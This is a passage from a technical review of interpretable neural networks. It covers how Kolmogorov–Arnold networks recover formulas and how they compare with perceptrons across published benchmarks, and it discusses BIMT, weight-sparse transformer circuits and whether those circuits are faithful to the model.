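Liu, Wang and colleagues demonstrate the whole process on f = exp(sin(πx) + y²), imagining a user who has only a list of values for x, y and f. The user trains a [2, 5, 1] KAN with both penalties, after which four of the five hidden neurons appear useless. Pruning removes these four and leaves three curves that look like a sine, a parabola and an exponential.

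The user can't just replace each curve with the function it resembles, because the network's intermediate values may be shifted and rescaled. Suppose the two inner curves are 2 sin(πx) + 0.3 and 2y² − 0.1. The hidden neuron's value is then h = 2(sin(πx) + y²) + 0.2, so the outer curve has to be exp(0.5h − 0.1) to produce exp(sin(πx) + y²). The program therefore fits each curve with c × f(ax + b) + d, where f is the chosen function. It searches over a grid of values for a and b, and finds c and d by linear regression.

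| Stage | Shape | Curves | Numbers that describe the curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before pruning | [2, 5, 1] | 15 | 120 spline coefficients |
| After pruning | [2, 1, 1] | 3 | 24 spline coefficients |
| After choosing functions | [2, 1, 1] | 3 | 12 values of a, b, c and d |

(The spline counts assume cubic splines on five intervals.)

A last round of training adjusts only the values in the bottom row. The loss falls to the limit of the computer's precision, and the program prints 1.0e^(1.0y² + 1.0 sin(3.14x)).

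The user can tell from that final drop in loss that the guesses were right, because a nearly correct function, such as a polynomial in place of the sine, would leave some error. This test depends on clean data. With measurement noise, the loss can't fall that far, and several formulas may fit about equally well.

A correct formula also holds outside the training range, unlike the BIMT network's approximate square.

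BIMT and KANs share one test problem, the distance √((x₁ − x₂)² + (x₃ − x₄)²). The BIMT network's layout made sense, but the printed formula for its last step fitted badly. Liu, Wang and colleagues started with a [4, 3, 3, 1] KAN, and automatic pruning reduced it to [4, 2, 1, 1]. A person would draw the same shape by hand, with two neurons for the differences, one for the sum of their squares, and a square root on the last connection.

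The smallest network isn't always the clearest. For the relativistic addition of velocities, (u + v)/(1 + uv), the researchers designed a five-layer KAN by hand, but training and pruning found one with only two layers. They explain this with a trick from physics. If artanh is the inverse of the hyperbolic tangent, then

(u + v)/(1 + uv) = tanh(artanh u + artanh v)

so one sum between two layers of curves is enough. (The paper prints arctan instead of artanh, which gives the wrong answer.) A physicist would recognise artanh u as the rapidity, a standard quantity in relativity. Someone who didn't know the concept would see two curves of unknown origin, and might either discover it or be stuck. Liu, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that such compression can make a network harder to interpret.

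A single curve may also combine several functions. When Liu and his coauthors trained a KAN on the motion of a relativistic particle, the program could not match the curve for kinetic energy, (1 − v²)^(−1/2) − 1 in suitable units, to a formula because its library contains only simple functions. They had to assume that the first step was squaring v, then fit the rest with a second small KAN.

Real problems seldom end with a loss at the limit of precision. In one physics application, Liu, Wang and colleagues looked for the boundary between electrons that spread through a material and electrons that stay in one place. The true boundary is αE + 2λ − 2 = 0, where E is the energy and α and λ describe the material. Their KAN classified about 99 per cent of cases correctly, and its formula was

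1.52E² + 21.06αE + 0.66E + 3.55α² + 0.91α + 45.13λ − 54.45 = 0

They suggest that a user could drop the small terms and round the rest to get close to the correct boundary. The result depends on how the user scales the equation first. If λ gets the coefficient 2, the constant becomes −2.41, and rounding gives the correct boundary. If αE gets the coefficient 1 instead, the constant becomes −2.59 and rounds to −3, which is wrong. The network had found the right terms, but someone who didn't already know the answer could not have been sure of the numbers.

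### Different seeds, different formulas

Like BIMT networks, KANs depend on their random starting values. Liu, Wang and colleagues report that some seeds leave the pruned network larger than necessary, even on the toy formula above. A grid that is too coarse has a similar effect, because the network combines several crude curves to make a good one.

Variation between seeds is sometimes informative. In *KAN 2.0*, three seeds led to three different but correct conserved quantities for a mass that oscillates in two dimensions: its energy in each direction and its angular momentum.

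In other cases one answer is better, and a user can find out which. The formula for relativistic mass is m = m₀/√(1 − v²/c²), which physicists often write as m₀γ, where γ = 1/√(1 − β²) and β = v/c. Liu and his coauthors gave a KAN both β and γ as extra inputs, and it used both, understandably, because γ is close to 1 + β²/2 at low speeds. They then made two versions of the trained network, each with one of the two connections removed, and retrained both. The error was 0.00065 without γ and 0.000002 without β, so γ was the better input to keep. Such comparisons are easy because the software saves a version of the network after every change.

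### Multiplication nodes

Scientific formulas are full of products, and KANs handle them awkwardly. For f = xy, Liu, Wang and colleagues found that a KAN pruned to two hidden neurons was using

2xy = (x + y)² − (x² + y²)

In *KAN 2.0*, a KAN with two hidden neurons appears to use the other identity, xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4. For x = 3 and y = 2, the first identity gives (25 − 13)/2 and the second gives (25 − 1)/4, both equal to 6. Liu and his coauthors admit that they needed some thought to see what the network was doing, even though they knew the answer was a product.

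Their remedy is MultKAN, a network in which some neurons multiply. The layer of curves works as before and produces a set of sums. An addition node passes on one of these sums unchanged, while a multiplication node passes on the product of two. After training on xy, the network used a single multiplication node, and all its curves were straight lines. Two carried x and y to the node, and a third carried the product to the output. Multiplication has no parameters to learn, so the sparsity penalties apply unchanged.

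Adding multiplication nodes makes products much easier to read, but it also gives the network another way to represent each formula. For positive x and y, xy can now be a multiplication node or exp(log x + log y), and which one the network learns depends on the penalties and the random seed.

### Neuron swaps return

A drawing of a larger KAN can be as tangled as one of a perceptron, since neither network's training depends on the order of its neurons. In *KAN 2.0*, Liu and his coauthors give each neuron a position and shorten the connections with BIMT's swaps, using the command `auto_swap`. They cite the BIMT papers as the source of the method, and this is the clearest documented link between BIMT and KANs.

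Liu told The Cognitive Revolution that the first modular addition network, trained without swaps, looked like a flattened double helix. He planned to fix this by letting the neurons' positions change during training, but Tegmark suggested swaps as the simplest thing to try. Liu and his coauthors describe an even simpler method for KANs, which uses swaps without BIMT's length penalty, so the swaps only make the network diagram tidier.

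They tested the command on two tasks. In multitask parity, the network receives ten bits in five pairs, and each of its five outputs should be 1 if exactly one bit in the matching pair is 1. Swapping revealed the five modules in both a KAN and a perceptron, though the KAN's were simpler.

The second task was hierarchical majority voting, with nine bits in groups of three. The perceptron's overall structure was unclear with or without swaps. The KAN's was already visible when training ended, before any swaps, and swapping only made its drawing tidier. So `auto_swap` doesn't explain the KAN's advantage on this task.

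Both tasks suit KANs well. The majority of three bits depends only on their sum, so a single curve can compute it by mapping sums of 0 and 1 to 0, and sums of 2 and 3 to 1. Parity works the same way, with a curve that maps sums of 0, 1 and 2 to 0, 1 and 0. A KAN therefore needs only one hidden neuron for each group, while a perceptron usually has to combine several fixed curves to get the same shape. Tasks that don't reduce to curves applied to sums would be a harder test. Liu and his coauthors compare drawings rather than scores such as Q, so the size of the KAN's advantage is unclear.

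### Finding structure without looking inside

*KAN 2.0* also describes a way to find structure without using the wiring, by treating the trained network as a function and examining its derivatives.

If f = g(x₁) + h(x₂), then changing x₂ has no effect on the slope of f with respect to x₁, so the mixed derivative ∂²f/∂x₁∂x₂ is zero everywhere. If f = g(x₁) × h(x₂), the mixed derivative of log |f| is zero. Another test finds variables that affect f only through some combination of them. For example, if f depends on x₁ and x₂ only through x₁² + x₂², then the other variables can change the length of the gradient with respect to x₁ and x₂ but not the line it lies along. The program applies such tests to larger and larger groups of variables to build a tree that shows how they combine.

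Liu and his coauthors tried this on (x₁² + x₂²)² + (x₃² + x₄²)² and on sin(x₁)/√(x₂² + x₃²). After enough training, the program recovered the correct tree from both KANs and perceptrons. Early in training on the second formula, both kinds of network appeared to be a product of three separate functions, and the correct grouping of x₂ and x₃ emerged only as the fit improved.

The result weakens the case for BIMT on the kind of problem for which Liu proposed structure regression. If the only aim is to learn how the variables in a smooth formula combine, an ordinary perceptron and a few derivatives may be enough, without a penalty that raises the loss. But a BIMT graph also shows where in the network the computation happens, which a user needs to know to disable or check a module.

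The results of the derivative tests can change with the random seed and with the threshold for treating a derivative as zero. The tests also rely on second derivatives, although training only matches the function's values. Adding 0.01 × sin(100x) to a function changes its value by at most 0.01 but can change its second derivative by as much as 100. Liu and his coauthors consider such extreme cases unlikely in practice, but they accept that the method works only if the trained network is smooth.

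## Deciding when a KAN is worth using

A KAN stores several numbers for every connection and takes longer to train than a perceptron of the same shape. People accept this because they hope for better predictions or a network they can interpret. A KAN can provide one without the other, so a user needs to know which matters for the task.

### A known result about knots

Liu, Wang and colleagues made their most ambitious test of interpretability in knot theory. A mathematical knot is a closed loop in space. Mathematicians tell knots apart by computing invariants, which stay the same however the loop bends or stretches. One invariant, the signature, comes from algebra, and others describe the geometry of the space around the knot.

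In 2021, researchers at DeepMind trained a perceptron to predict the signature from other invariants. It relied mostly on three of them: the longitudinal translation λ, and the real and imaginary parts of the meridional translation, μr and μi. Mathematicians then noticed that the signature closely follows a quantity called the slope,

λμr/(μr² + μi²)

and proved a limit on how far the slope can be from twice the signature.

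Liu, Wang and colleagues gave 17 invariants to a KAN with a single hidden neuron and 14 outputs for the possible signatures. Its 31 curves have six spline coefficients each, for a total of about 200 parameters.

| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's perceptron, four layers of 300 neurons | about 300,000 | 78.0% |
| KAN with one hidden neuron | about 200 | 81.6% |
| Small perceptron, found later at Georgia Tech | 60 | 80% |

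The last row comes from a note that Liu, Wang and colleagues added after their preprint appeared. The note shows that the problem can be solved without a large network of either kind, which greatly weakens the comparison.

The KAN's darkest curves belonged to μr, μi and λ, so the researchers could still see which inputs mattered without a separate analysis. Their result also differed from DeepMind's, which had ranked μi above μr. When they trained on one variable at a time, μr gave 65.0 per cent accuracy and μi only 43.8 per cent.

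Getting a formula took much more human guidance. The most accurate automatic formula scored 84.0 per cent, slightly above the slope's 83.1, but it nests sines, tangents, arctangents and exponentials, and nobody could recognise the slope in it. The researchers then assumed that the answer was a ratio of two polynomials, and obtained

4.76λμr/(3.09μi + 6.05μr² + 3.54μi²)

with 82.8 per cent accuracy. This resembles the slope, but the two squared terms should have equal coefficients and the term 3.09μi should not be there. The researchers also knew the slope formula when they chose to look for a ratio. A mathematician without it would have had to guess both the form and the correction.

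Finally, Liu, Wang and colleagues trained 200 KANs to find any relation among 18 invariants, without choosing one as the target. The networks fell into three groups, each with a relation that mathematicians already knew, and one of these relations was true by definition. The researchers say they found nothing new.

### What the original paper says about speed and accuracy

Liu, Wang and colleagues call slow training the biggest bottleneck of KANs, which are "usually 10x slower than MLPs [multi-layer perceptrons], given the same number of parameters". KANs are slow because every connection has its own curve, so the computer can't run one function over a large batch of numbers. The researchers consider the slowness an engineering problem, because they had not tried hard to make their code efficient. They recommend MLPs to anyone who needs fast training, and KANs for small scientific problems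 where accuracy or interpretability matters more than speed.

The researchers' own evidence on the accuracy of KANs is mixed. On a differential equation, a KAN had a hundredth of a perceptron's squared error with a hundredth of its parameters. They concede that this comparison may have been unfair to the perceptron, because the exact solution was a short formula, sin(πx) sin(πy²). On a collection of equations from Richard Feynman's physics textbooks, KANs and perceptrons did about equally well on average. The researchers suspect that these equations were too simple to show a difference.

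### Comparisons on equal terms

*KAN or MLP* (Yu, Yu and Wang, 2024) was the first broad attempt at a fair comparison, matching KANs and multilayer perceptrons by number of parameters or arithmetic operations. Perceptrons generally did better at machine learning tasks, including vision, language and audio, and KANs did better only at representing formulas. Perceptrons with spline activation functions matched or beat KANs on formulas too. KANs also forgot old classes of data more than perceptrons did when trained on new ones, although Liu, Wang and colleagues had found that KANs forgot less when learning a curve with five peaks.

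More recent work in physics shows how much such results depend on tuning. In *Neural variational Skyrmions as a topological benchmark*, Hashimoto, Murata and Ogiwara (2026) carried out more than a thousand training runs on the Skyrme model, which treats protons and neutrons as stable twists in a field. The network gives the field at every point in space, and training lowers the field's energy, so a lower final energy means a better solution. The table shows average energies over five seeds for a system of two particles. Tanh and GELU are activation functions for the perceptron, and GELU is similar in shape to SiLU.

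| What the researchers held equal | KAN | Perceptron, tanh | Perceptron, GELU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training steps and learning rate | 2.357053 | 2.357939 | 2.357197 |
| Training steps, with the learning rate tuned for each network | 2.356997 | 2.357427 | 2.357048 |
| 30 seconds of training | 2.357219 | 2.357811 | 2.357120 |
| 120 seconds of training | 2.357028 | 2.357113 | 2.356989 |

In the first row, the KAN beats the tanh perceptron by 0.00089. Changing the perceptron's activation function to GELU reduces this lead to 0.00014. With tuned learning rates, the lead is 0.00005. When the networks train for equal time, the GELU perceptron is ahead after 30 seconds, and the two are too close to separate after 120 seconds.

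The KANs kept two advantages. Their results varied less between seeds, and small KANs succeeded more often on a harder version of the task, in which the particles start at random positions. With three particles and roughly 8,000 parameters, the KAN found the right solution in 19 of 20 runs and the perceptron in 13. With about 13,000 parameters, the counts were 17 and 16. A user who can use a slightly larger perceptron therefore loses little by choosing it over a KAN.

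Hashimoto and colleagues also rewrote the KAN software, because the official version spent most of each training step sending instructions to the graphics card. Their KANs took 1.5 to 5 times as long per step as their perceptrons. This supports the view that the original tenfold slowdown was partly an engineering problem.

Tuning has been blamed for much of the disagreement between published comparisons. For example, *Kolmogorov Arnold Networks and Multi-Layer Perceptrons* (2026) reports that a KAN predicted the cubes of numbers with a squared error of 15, while a perceptron had an error of 2,600. A well-trained perceptron can follow a cubic curve closely, so an error that large probably comes from the training rather than the architecture.

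In aerodynamics, the choice depends on whether accuracy or size matters more. *Kolmogorov Arnold networks (KAN) for aerodynamic prediction* (2026) found that the perceptron was slightly but consistently more accurate. The best KAN was much smaller than the best perceptron and trained significantly faster, even though KANs are slower per parameter.

On tabular data, KANs look somewhat better than they did in 2024. *Is the Statistical Advantage Worth the Cost?* (2026) reports higher test accuracy for KANs on 9 of 12 datasets. If the two methods were equally good, KANs would win on nine or more datasets about 7 per cent of the time. The result is encouraging, but a count of wins doesn't show how large the differences were.

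### Vision and control

In *KAN-Dreamer*, Shi and Luan (2025) tested KANs in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error. They started from DreamerV3, which learns a model of its surroundings and practises inside that model. The task was to make a simulated figure walk, using only images. They replaced one part of the program at a time and kept the total at about 10.5 million parameters. They also tried FastKAN, a variant that builds its curves from bell-shaped bumps, which computers can evaluate faster than splines.

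| Part replaced | Original program | KAN | FastKAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processing of images | 1.1 hours | 3.5 hours | 2.5 hours |
| Prediction of rewards and of when an episode ends | 1.1 hours | 1.5 hours | just under 1 hour |
| Choice and evaluation of actions | 1.1 hours | over 8 hours | 2.5 hours |

The times are how long each version took to reach a score of 900. All of them eventually scored between 940 and 977.

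The image result is weak evidence about learned curves. The KANs replaced a convolutional network, which is designed to exploit the relations between neighbouring pixels, but they received the image as one long list of numbers. Shi and Luan blame the loss of this built-in knowledge. The last row is a fairer test because KANs replaced perceptrons, and the KANs did clearly worse. On predictions, FastKAN matched the perceptron but didn't meaningfully improve on it. One task isn't enough to judge how KANs perform in reinforcement learning generally, but this one gives no reason to prefer them.

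For language, the matched comparison by Yu and colleagues favours perceptrons, although it dates from 2024.

### The cost on a chip

Some networks run on specialized chips, for example in communications equipment, where they must be fast and use little power. They are trained elsewhere, so the only resources that matter are those required to run the trained network. In *Hardware-Oriented Inference Complexity of Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks*, Khalid, Freire and colleagues (2026) calculated these requirements from the networks' structure.

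A cubic spline has only four nonzero basis functions at any input, however fine its grid. A chip that skips the others needs six multiplications per connection: four for the spline, one for the SiLU part and one to scale the input. A perceptron needs one per connection, so a KAN of the same shape needs about six times as many. The usual formula for graphics cards counts every basis function and gives 1,563 operations for a connection with 50 grid intervals, which greatly overstates the computation needed on such a chip.

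A KAN can compensate by being narrower. A KAN with two hidden layers of about 25 neurons each uses as many multiplications as a perceptron with two hidden layers of 64. Whether 25 are enough depends on the task, and Khalid and colleagues did not test accuracy or build a chip. They also warn that a KAN fills a chip's memory sooner, because each connection stores several coefficients. Moving data in and out of memory can then use more resources than the arithmetic.

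### What remains if each network can imitate the other

*On the expressiveness and spectral bias of KANs* (2024) proves that, under certain conditions, KANs and perceptrons can represent the same functions. The perceptrons in the proof use an activation function σ(z) that is zero for negative z and zᵏ for positive z. Any such perceptron can be converted into a KAN with a similar number of parameters. The reverse conversion requires the KAN's curves to be pure splines, without the SiLU part. With k = 2, for example, two neurons reproduce a parabola exactly, because σ(x) + σ(−x) = x².

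According to *A Practitioner's Guide to Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025), a KAN with width W, depth L and G grid intervals has on the order of GW²L parameters, while the perceptron constructed from it has on the order of G²W⁴L. Ignoring constant factors, the ratio is GW², or 500 when G is 5 and W is 10. But this ratio applies to one construction, and a much smaller perceptron may do the same job. In Hashimoto and colleagues' experiments, GELU perceptrons needed between 0.6 and 4.4 times as many parameters as KANs to reach the same energy.

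A KAN might still be easier to train on certain functions. Perceptrons usually learn slow variations first and fast oscillations much later, a tendency called spectral bias. *On the expressiveness and spectral bias of KANs* gives a theoretical argument that a single KAN layer avoids this bias, and reports experiments in which KANs consistently showed less of it. This should help with rapidly oscillating targets but could do harm with noisy data, because noise also varies quickly.

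Yu and colleagues' spline perceptrons did well on formulas, which suggests that the accuracy there comes from learning the curves, whether they are on the connections or the neurons. The position of the curves matters more for interpretability, because networks with the curves on the neurons were much harder to read in Liu, Wang and colleagues' tests.

### Are the formulas stable?

If a small change in training produces a different formula from the same data, the user can't trust either formula as an explanation. Sovrano and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Symbolic Regression for Robustness-Improved Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, tested this on ten physics formulas by varying the random seed, network width, penalty strength and number of pruning rounds. The standard program matched each curve separately to a function from a list of 25.

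The standard program was often unreliable. On one formula, its squared test error over three seeds averaged 1,310, with a standard deviation of 2,210. One cause is that several functions can fit the same short curve almost equally well, so a tiny change in the curve can change which one fits best. Another is that a function that fits its own curve well can disrupt the rest of the network.

Sovrano and colleagues therefore test each candidate function inside the network. Their program replaces one curve with a candidate function, retrains the whole network for 100 steps, records the loss and restores the earlier state. After trying every candidate, it keeps the one with the lowest loss and moves on to the next curve. This reduced the error on the same formula to 0.74, with a standard deviation of 0.39. When they varied the other settings, versions of this method had the lowest median error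 on seven of the ten formulas.

The improvement takes a lot of extra training. Testing 25 functions for 100 steps each takes 2,500 steps per curve, or 77,500 for the 31 curves of the knot network.

A stable error also doesn't guarantee a stable formula. Sovrano and colleagues looked at the formulas but did not measure how often two seeds gave the same one. They also switched off the standard program's option to favor simple functions, so the program's normal results may be somewhat more consistent.

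### Can people read a larger KAN?

The number of curves in a KAN grows with the square of its width. The knot network has 31 curves, and a patient reader can look at them all. The smaller KAN in Hashimoto and colleagues' harder test has four hidden layers of 16 neurons and 880 curves. Hashimoto and colleagues hope such curves might reveal hidden mathematical structure in the field, but pruning would have to remove nearly all of them before a person could study the rest.

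Even small KANs can produce unreadable formulas. In a harder version of Liu, Wang and colleagues' electron problem, the automatically generated formula was 97.1 per cent accurate but contained sines and arctangents inside other functions. Replacing the curves by hand with straight lines and parabolas gave a more readable formula with 95.4 per cent accuracy. It still did not match the true formula, which contains an exponential and a hyperbolic cosine.

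In the paper, Alice, an imaginary doctoral student, makes these choices. Neither Liu, Wang and colleagues nor Sovrano and colleagues tested KANs with real users. A useful experiment would give people either a KAN's curves or a perceptron with a standard explanation, ask them to predict how the output changes for new inputs, and compare their accuracy and how long they took.

### Asking a language model to read the curves

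A language model can help turn a KAN's learned curves into formulas. Harvey, Ruehle and colleagues (2025) describe a method called KAN-LEx in *Symbolic Regression with Multimodal Large Language Models and Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks*. It gives GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that accepts images, a plot of each curve and prompts it for a formula. Ordinary software fits the constants in the formula. The program keeps a population of candidate formulas and prompts the model for better ones, using the plot and pairs of earlier attempts.

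The model doesn't need a fixed list of functions, so it can suggest one that the user had not considered. In a test without KANs on 20 functions of one variable, it found the exact formula for 13, while Mathematica's FindFormula command found it for 8. When FindFormula failed, it often returned a long polynomial that fitted well but didn't help explain the function.

With KANs, Harvey and colleagues recovered exp(sin(πx) + y²), xy and xy/z. The last example shows how the pieces fit together. After pruning, the KAN had four curves, which the language model identified as

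2.026 log x, 2.029 log y, −2.029 log z and 64.6 exp(0.493w)

(leaving out added constants), where w is the sum of the first three. Multiplying 2.029 by 0.493 gives 1.000, so the exponential turns the sum of logarithms into xy/z. Software and the language model, prompted again, then simplify the combined expression.

These are three small formulas with known answers, and the researchers chose the shape of each KAN through several rounds of pruning and retraining. The researchers don't expect the method to beat the best symbolic regression programs. A newer model might produce better formulas, but it would still have only the curve that the KAN learned over a limited range to work from. With inputs from −3 to 3, GPT-4o approximated a Bessel function, a wave that slowly shrinks, with more familiar functions. It identified the Bessel function only when the range was −10 to 10 and the instructions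 favoured special functions.

### Choosing a method

Liu, Wang and colleagues' abstract limits the claimed advantage of KANs to small scientific tasks, so weak results on images or robot control don't contradict it. *Scientific Machine Learning with Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025), a review, describes uses of this kind, such as predicting how sand deforms under load. Some of the criticism still stands, because the 60-parameter perceptron and the Skyrme results concern science problems too, and the original KAN paper also presents KANs as a way to improve today's deep learning models.

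If the goal is only prediction, an ordinary network is the sensible starting point. The user should try at least two activation functions and several learning rates before concluding that a KAN is better, and should compare the two networks at equal training time. A KAN may still be preferable if the network has to be very small or if the target oscillates quickly. On a specialized chip, a cubic KAN saves multiplications only if it reaches the required accuracy with no more than about 40 per cent of the ordinary network's width.

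A KAN makes most sense when there are few inputs, the data are clean, and someone who knows the subject will look at the curves. It can show, for example, which variables matter or that one of them enters through a logarithm, even if no complete formula emerges. If pruning leaves hundreds of curves, or different seeds give formulas that disagree, most of this advantage is lost.

If only the formula matters, symbolic regression is worth trying first. It can be applied directly to the data or with the help of an ordinary network, whose derivatives can show how to split the problem into parts. Liu, Wang and colleagues object that symbolic regression often fails without giving the user anything to work with, which is a good reason to try a KAN next but not to skip symbolic regression.

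BIMT shows where a network carries out each part of its computation. It suits a user who wants to disable a module and see what breaks, or who is studying a task such as modular addition, where the inputs are arbitrary symbols. There is little reason to use it to recover a smooth formula, which a KAN can show more directly.

Whichever method produces a formula, the user should set aside some data from outside the training range to test it. Many wrong formulas fit well inside that range, but few also predict data outside it.

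## Trying the idea on transformers and language models

Training networks to be interpretable can make today's most capable AI safer only if it works on language models, which are transformers. Liu and colleagues adapted BIMT to transformers but tested it on only one very small model. The evidence about larger models comes from other methods that share one of BIMT's aims, such as having few connections or placing similar neurons side by side.

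### Inside a transformer

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and predicts the next token. It represents each token as a list of numbers, and each layer adds its results to that list instead of replacing it. This list is called the residual stream, and its length is the model's width.

Each layer has an attention block and a perceptron block. Attention moves information between tokens through several independent heads. In each head, tables of weights turn a token's list of numbers into a query, a key and a value. The head multiplies the current token's query by an earlier token's key, entry by entry, and adds up the products. The higher the total, the more of the earlier token's value the head copies into the current token's stream. When a model writes code, for example, a head can carry the type of an opening quotation mark forward to the place where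 the quotation has to close. The perceptron block then processes each token separately.

Most transformers also normalise the stream before each block. The standard method, layer normalisation, subtracts the average of the entries and divides by their standard deviation.

### What BIMT has to change

Liu and colleagues apply the length penalty to every trained weight matrix, including those that produce the queries, keys and values. Swaps are harder to adapt because they must leave the network's function unchanged.

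In an attention block, the program can swap two neurons in the same head or two whole heads, but it can't move one neuron to another head, because each head decides separately which tokens to copy from. The matching entries of the query and key also have to move together, since the head multiplies them in pairs. Grouping a layer of 32 neurons into eight heads of four reduces the number of allowed orders from about 2.6 × 10³⁵ to about 4.4 × 10¹⁵.

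The residual stream is even more restrictive. Every block adds to the same list, so the fifth entry at the bottom of the network is also the fifth entry at the top, and all the layers have to share one order. In a deeper transformer, that order has to suit more layers. Suppose a swap lowers the length penalty by 0.40 in the first layer but raises it by 0.15 in each of the next three. The total rises by 0.05, so the program rejects the swap.

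Liu and colleagues removed layer normalisation because it reduces sparsity. For example, normalising a stream that holds 3, 0, 0 and 0 gives 1.73, −0.58, −0.58 and −0.58, so three inactive neurons become active. Normalisation also makes the penalty easy to avoid. Halving every entry in the stream doesn't change the normalised result, so the network can shrink the weights that write to the stream without affecting its output. Liu and colleagues report that their two-layer transformer worked fine without normalisation, but large transformers usually need some form of it to train reliably.

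### One small regression task

The test was a very simple case of in-context learning, where a network works out a rule from examples in its input. The transformer received a number x₁, the product y₁ = wx₁ and a new number x, but not the weight w. It had to output wx, which equals (y₁/x₁)x. If the inputs are 2, 5 and 3, for example, w is 2.5 and the answer is 7.5. The transformer had two layers, a width of 32 and one attention head.

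Anyone repeating the test will find two different ranges for the inputs. The main text gives a range of 1 to 3 for w and −1 to 1 for the inputs, but the appendix gives 1 to 3 for the inputs. The appendix is more likely to be right, because the researchers say they kept x₁ away from zero, where the division is undefined.

After training, the predictions were good and the connectivity graph clearly showed which neurons were active. Earlier work had found that transformers encode w linearly, so that a weighted sum of neurons recovers it, but had difficulty locating it. In the BIMT network, several neurons in the residual stream correlated with w, though none determined it alone. Neurons 8 and 9 together carried information about w, as did 11 and 19, but nonlinearly. When the researchers allowed values of x₁ close to zero, predictions for those values were poor, and the activations of two such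 neurons split into four regions with abrupt boundaries.

BIMT therefore narrowed the search for w, but no single neuron represented it, whereas in the distance formula one neuron held the sum under the square root. With BIMT, the error more than doubled, and the modularity score was only 0.161. Liu and colleagues looked at correlations but did not disable the pairs. Replacing a pair's activations with their averages would show whether the predictions depend on that pair.

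No larger trial of BIMT on a transformer seems to have appeared by December 2026. Liu and colleagues suggested fine-tuning a large language model with BIMT instead of training one from scratch, but no one seems to have tried this either.

### The third reviewer's objection

The journal's third reviewer doubted that placing and swapping neurons would scale and that the results would replicate. Tiny changes to the starting weights had already altered the modular addition network, and the reviewer expected outcomes to vary more as networks grow, so repeated training runs might share no typical modular structure.

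This is a serious problem for large language models, because few organisations can afford to retrain one even once to check an interpretation. Anyone who can't retrain has to test the interpretation on the one model they have, and shouldn't expect it to apply to the next.

Liu and colleagues proposed two plans but tested neither. To improve scaling, they would arrange modules in a hierarchy, with complicated modules divided into simpler ones. If every module had ten parts, a reader could reach any of 10,000 small parts in four steps. Mengistu and colleagues had found that penalizing connections can produce such a hierarchy, though only in small evolved networks. To deal with variation between runs, Liu and colleagues would look for equivalence classes, sets of networks that differ only superficially. But two language models may also differ in what they have learned, and equivalence classes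 would not remove that difference.

### Keeping one weight in a thousand

The large-scale work closest to BIMT comes from OpenAI. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained language models on Python code and forced most of the weights to be exactly zero. After every training step, their method set all but the largest weights in each weight matrix to zero. The share it kept fell gradually during the first half of training, to about one weight in 1,000 in the sparsest models. Most experiments used models with eight layers and a width of 2,048.

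This constraint limits the number of connections, whereas BIMT's penalty limits their total weighted length. It doesn't shrink the surviving weights, and the user doesn't need a cutoff to decide which connections count. The models also avoid BIMT's problem with normalisation because they divide the stream by its root mean square without subtracting the average, which leaves inactive neurons at zero. For example, a stream of 3, 0, 0 and 0 becomes 2, 0, 0 and 0.

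The researchers wrote 20 tasks that require the model to choose between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task, a program searched for the smallest circuit that could do it with the rest of the model held at its average activations. The circuit had to reach a loss of 0.15, or a probability of about 0.86 for the right answer. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar overall loss on code. Deleting only the circuit severely damaged performance.

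One circuit determines whether a string closes with a single or a double quotation mark. A neuron in the first perceptron block detects quotation marks, and another distinguishes the two types. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string. The circuit has 12 nodes (neurons and other single channels) and nine connections.

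Another circuit counts how deeply one list is nested inside another by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. If the model counts this way, a very long list should dilute the signal and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The complete model did make this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. The researchers had not known about this failure before they used the circuit to predict it, which makes it better evidence than a tidy diagram.

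However, the researchers examined only three circuits by hand, at about a day each, and chose them because they looked simple. The components of the quotation circuit have only 41 connections to the rest of the model, so a reader might have found the circuit without knowing the task. The bracket circuit's channels have 283 such connections, and there are another 1,217 in parts that the researchers left out of their description.

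Neurons in these models have no positions, so locality can't explain the results. They come mainly from having few connections, with some help from a limit that allows only about one in four activations to be nonzero. This fits Clune and colleagues' finding that connection length made little difference to modularity in small networks. Nobody has shown whether a length penalty would help at this scale.

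Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. One reason is that graphics chips are built to multiply solid blocks of numbers, and the scattered weights of a sparse model don't form such blocks. An H100 can do about 989 trillion operations a second on solid blocks, but only about 60 trillion of other kinds. Training also still calculates an adjustment for every deleted weight, because a deleted weight may later be restored.

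Better software could recover some of the lost efficiency, but Gao and colleagues say that models with scattered weights can never match dense ones. They also found it hard to keep the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, describes the same limit a year later.

### Are the small circuits real?

A small circuit that does the task isn't necessarily the circuit the model uses. In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the method on models trained on short stories. The sparse models again had smaller circuits on two of three tasks, but only some did on the third, choosing between a full stop and a question mark.

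Drori then ran the search program on a nonsense version of the task. The real task is to follow a name with "he" or "she", while the nonsense version is to follow a male name with "is" and a female name with "when", which no model had learned to do. The program still found a circuit that was more than 95 per cent accurate, with about 30 nodes compared with about ten for the real task. Switching off selected nodes can therefore create a circuit that the model never had.

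A test on new sentences was just as worrying. The model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two people in a sentence. Drori ran the search 100 times on sentences where the two people had opposite genders, and 77 runs found a sufficiently accurate circuit. Many of these circuits failed almost completely when both people had the same gender, although the full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.81. The failing circuits had apparently picked the pronoun for the opposite of the second person's gender, a shortcut the full model can't have been relying on.

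Normalisation explains part of the problem. Removing nodes makes the stream's values smaller, and the final normalisation scales them back up, so a few surviving nodes can have far more influence than in the full model. When Drori fixed the scaling at its original values, the circuits became much larger.

Drori points out that these results are evidence against the search, not against sparse training. Drori also set removed nodes to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues replaced them with averages. Averages may give more faithful circuits, but with averages the pronoun task needed about 100 nodes.

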